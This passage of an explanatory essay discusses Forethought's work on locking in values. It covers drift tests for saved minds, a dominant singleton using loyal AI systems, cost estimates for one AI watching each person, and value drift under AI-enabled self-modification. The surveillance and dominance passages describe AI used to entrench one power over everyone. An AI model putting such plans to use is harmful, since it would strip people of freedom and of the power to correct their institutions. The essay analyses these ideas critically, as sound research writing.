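Suppose the engineer comes back after thirty years and argues that elections do more harm than good. She may have drifted, or she may have found out something that the founders would have wanted to know. Forethought offers three signs of drift:

- The founders stated their values so clearly that any sensible listener would see a contradiction.
- A fresh copy of the mind hears an accurate summary of the new view, and is confident that it breaks a rule that should never be broken.
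- The verdict depends on something that the mind itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The last of these tests is the most useful, because it doesn't treat the older opinion as correct. If half the judges oppose votes for copies only because they heard about the millionaire first, neither verdict is much evidence of what the founders valued. But a bad argument could be persuasive whatever order the judges hear things in, so passing this test doesn't show the new view is right.

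Asking a less-informed copy is much more conservative. If a government in 1700 had saved the minds of its founders, a fresh copy today would be alarmed to learn from an accurate summary that women can vote and nobody can own slaves. The test detects departures from the original values but does not distinguish moral discovery from corruption. Forethought admits that its remedies would hold back changes that come from reflection, which many institutions would hopefully want to allow.

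An institution that feared drift enough could avoid the problem by refusing to learn. If its judges kept rejecting the founders' values because of some argument, it could choose a safe compromise and build a simple AI system to recognise and block that argument. It could go further and ban philosophy, or halt all technological progress so that no unfamiliar cases arose. Even incoherent values could last in such a society, because nobody would be allowed to notice the incoherence. But it would also give up every cure and invention it hadn't already found.

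### Why lasting stability needs a dominant power

None of this would work for long if a rival could conquer the institution, as the Allies did when they ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Forethought's claims about very long periods therefore concern an institution that is already dominant and can make as many reliably loyal AI systems as it wants. Such an institution is a kind of singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top.

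Dominance protects an institution against rivals and also makes the other remedies practical. A company that spent a year checking every new AI system would lose to one that spent a week. An institution without competitors could take the year, and it could keep using an older, slower design that it understood well.

Loyal machines would replace soldiers who might rebel, and perhaps leaders who die. The evidence on how much a leader's death matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated.

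A dominant institution would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space on their own. At the extreme, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. A 2023 Forethought report estimates that renting enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the slow end of Forethought's historical range, the cost after thirty years would be about $3 trillion a year. The price may not keep falling that fast, because current hardware is approaching physical limits. But much less surveillance might be enough. Such an institution could also still let people vote on how it governed.

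Forethought is most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve it by stagnating completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require leaving Earth and surviving changes in the universe over that time. Leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and puts the chance that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more. These estimates are about whether such stability is possible, not whether anyone will achieve it. Forethought considers its arguments about storing information and fending off outsiders solid. It is less sure that minds would keep their goals, because it can't rule out every source of drift, though it knows of no convincing objection to total stability.

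To have an even chance of keeping its values for a million years, an institution must have an average risk of losing them below about one in 1.4 million per year. For a trillion years, the figure is about one in 1.4 trillion. No track record could confirm this in time to be useful. After 10,000 years without a failure, an observer could be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk had been below about one in 3,300. The institution might grow safer as it learned from its mistakes, but the initial case for trusting it would have to rest almost entirely on argument.

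### Machines that follow values they can change

The remedies so far treat the founders' values as fixed and are meant to keep machines aligned with them. Many people would prefer AI systems that follow whatever humans want at the time. In 2026 some writers on AI alignment worried that this could be unstable in a different way. Sufficiently advanced AI would give people the means to change what they want, through persuasion, genetic engineering or devices connected to the brain. The AI would then follow the new wants and help people change them again, so its own actions would keep altering the goals it was meant to follow.

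Suppose people ask for help to become less jealous. Almost everyone approves, and it works. Less jealous people see less point in exclusive relationships, so they ask to feel less attached to any one person. People with weaker attachments see little reason to raise their own children. A majority supports each step, yet the first generation might have been horrified by the result. The people who took each step had thought about it, so it would be odd to call any single step drift, even though nobody had thought about the whole sequence.

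A simple model shows what separates a stable loop from an unstable one. Suppose that each year technology enlarges any departure from the original values by a fraction *g*, while human nature pulls people back by a fraction *k*. The departure is then multiplied each year by

1 + *g* − *k*

If the pull is stronger than technology by 5 percentage points, the departure halves about every 14 years; if technology is stronger by 5 points, the departure grows a hundredfold in about 94 years. If the two are equal, nothing corrects the small random changes of fashion, and they add up like a random walk. After 10,000 steps in random directions, a walker is typically about 100 steps from where they started. Human values can change in so many directions that a walk among them would hardly ever return to its starting point.

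Genes have supplied much of that pull, and the genetic technology that worries Grace could weaken it just as AI was strengthening the push.

One response is that a superintelligent system that really cared about humanity would foresee all this. At the very least, it could cure some diseases, prevent anyone from building a more dangerous successor and switch itself off. That is a good answer if the system cares about what people today would want on reflection, but not if its designers told it to serve whoever is alive, because at every stage those people are satisfied with the next change. The designers therefore have to decide how much say the people of the past should have, and they can't leave that question to the system without having already answered it.

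Nobody has measured *g* or *k*, so any estimate of how likely a runaway loop is would be a guess. One writer who worries about it puts the chance at roughly a half. The loop would matter less if people spread into space faster than they changed, because separate settlements would change in different directions and some might keep what others lost. We currently have no reason to expect settlement to be that fast.

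### Should anyone want values to stay the same?

Moral progress is a reason to keep values open to change. People who are glad that slavery ended should also be glad that no earlier society could lock in its values for a million years. They should also suspect that some of their own values are as bad as the ones their ancestors defended.

Forethought's essay on moral convergence gives reasons to doubt that the record is so encouraging. We learned our values from the process we are judging, so it naturally seems to us to have moved in the right direction. If Nazi Germany had won the Second World War, people raised with its values might also believe that morality had progressed. By some standards, much has got worse. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Someone who thinks it good to create happy lives could also regret that families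 have shrunk, since the United States might have over a billion people if its birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

Past moral improvements often happened because people protested against their own mistreatment. Chickens can't protest, and designers could make digital minds that enjoyed serving and never complained. Openness to change may therefore fail to correct some of the worst mistakes of the future. But a society that had locked in its values couldn't correct those mistakes either, so doubts about progress are a better argument for improving how values change than for preventing them from changing.

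C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, had a different objection to settling the future's values. In lectures in 1943, he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation shapes the next, which then partly rebels. If one generation learned to give its descendants whatever values it liked, all later generations would have less power than it did, however impressive their machines. Even within that generation, only a small group of "Conditioners" would choose those values. The government Forethought describes, run by the saved minds of its founders, is close to what he feared.

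Lewis thought that the Conditioners would also lose their moral guidance. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed bound them as well, but people who could manufacture any conscience they liked would have none of their own and would have to act on whatever impulse was strongest.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. A mother who learns that hormones helped produce her love for her daughter doesn't usually stop loving her, and the love still gives her a reason to treat her daughter well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed Lewis in a 2024 series of essays on AI, likewise thinks that people can regard values as part of nature without becoming tyrants. Lewis himself wanted every generation to live by the same traditional morality, and objected to one generation replacing it with its own inventions. Anyone following him would need to say which traditions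 belong to that morality, and many traditions accepted slavery.

The complaint about power is harder to answer, though doing nothing doesn't avoid it. If no generation chooses what its descendants will value, competition, fashion and advertising may shape those values instead, which would leave the descendants no freer than if a committee had shaped them.

### What do we owe to minds with other values?

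Carlsmith also questions whether different values are reason enough to want control. Some people who fear AI argue that even a small difference in values could produce a future that is worthless to us. He points out that the same reasoning applies to other humans, whose values also differ from ours. Yet decent people don't try to take power from everyone who disagrees with them. They rely on tolerance, fair bargains and respect for boundaries, which allow a monk and a casino owner to live in the same town. We could treat descendants and AI systems with strange values the same way.

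However, meeting a mind with other values is different from deciding to create one. A person can prefer that a friend not open a casino without wronging the casino owner, and a parent can hope to raise a kind child without being intolerant of anyone. Tolerance also depends on some balance of power. The monk can safely tolerate his neighbours while the law protects his monastery, but might not be able to if they controlled the courts and wanted his land. So respect for other values is a good reason not to attack or enslave existing minds, but a weaker reason to stop caring which minds we create.

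Future people might also deserve a say in advance. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers someone deciding whether to adopt a child. She may not want one now but expects to love being a parent if she adopts. Pettigrew suggests treating her as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decision but should give some weight to the selves who will live with it. She may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her.

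Suppose her present self would give life as a parent 2 out of 10 and life without children 6, while her later self as a parent would give them 9 and 3. If the present self's opinion has weight *w* and the later self's has the rest, adopting comes out ahead when

2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* is less than 0.6. Pettigrew admits that his approach doesn't determine the weights. In this case that leaves the answer open, since reasonable people could choose 0.5 or 0.7.

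He thinks societies face a similar problem when they try to shape the far future, and that it is much easier to exploit there. The self who loves being a parent will exist only if the woman adopts, so adopting helps to create the person who will approve of it. A government that planned to leave its descendants a ruined planet could edit them to love deserts, then count their delight in favour of the plan. To prevent this, Pettigrew's approach would need a rule about which future selves' values count, and that rule would have to come from somebody's present values.

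### Would reflection bring people together?

These conflicts would be less painful if careful thought led everyone to the same values. People wouldn't need to lock in their current opinions or fear how those opinions might change, and they could let AI help them think. Some disagreements would surely disappear, because many rest on mistakes about facts or logic. Each person might be able to simulate millions of years of their own reflection from many starting points.

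In its essay on convergence, Forethought is sceptical about where this would lead. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may be very strange. People might learn them and carry on as before, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs do force people to act, people may prefer not to learn the facts. Suppose you would conclude, after ages of reflection, that your partner's happiness matters no more than a stranger's. You might still buy your partner a birthday present today, and feel that your wiser self had become someone you didn't want to be.

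If there are no such facts, Forethought sees even less reason for people to agree. They would start with different intuitions and have different ideas about how to reflect, such as how far to trust a simple theory over a strong feeling. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences were the happiest, including experiences that no human has had.

This case is persuasive against exact agreement. Forethought thinks exact agreement is needed because it believes only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. If many different futures would be excellent, rough agreement might be enough. Groups that disagree could also trade. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary moral views make a paradise of the Milky Way, while those who want the greatest total happiness settle the other reachable galaxies, so both groups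 get almost everything they wanted.

Convergence would also weaken Forethought's claim that an institution could preserve almost any values. Forethought writes in its report on lock-in that institutions might all end up behaving similarly if they thought hard enough about philosophy. In that case, only institutions that refused to do this could keep their distinctive values.

The report suggests a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. A constitution could forbid anyone to abolish elections but let voters change everything else. Even people who want values to keep changing may need some stability of this kind, since otherwise the first group to gain enough power could lock in its own values. But a ruler who could edit voters' values could win every election without abolishing any. The constitution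 would also have to protect how people form their values, for instance by banning edits without consent and letting citizens see who trained the AI systems that advise them. Its drafters would have to decide in advance which influences on voters count as fair, and later generations might want to reopen that question.
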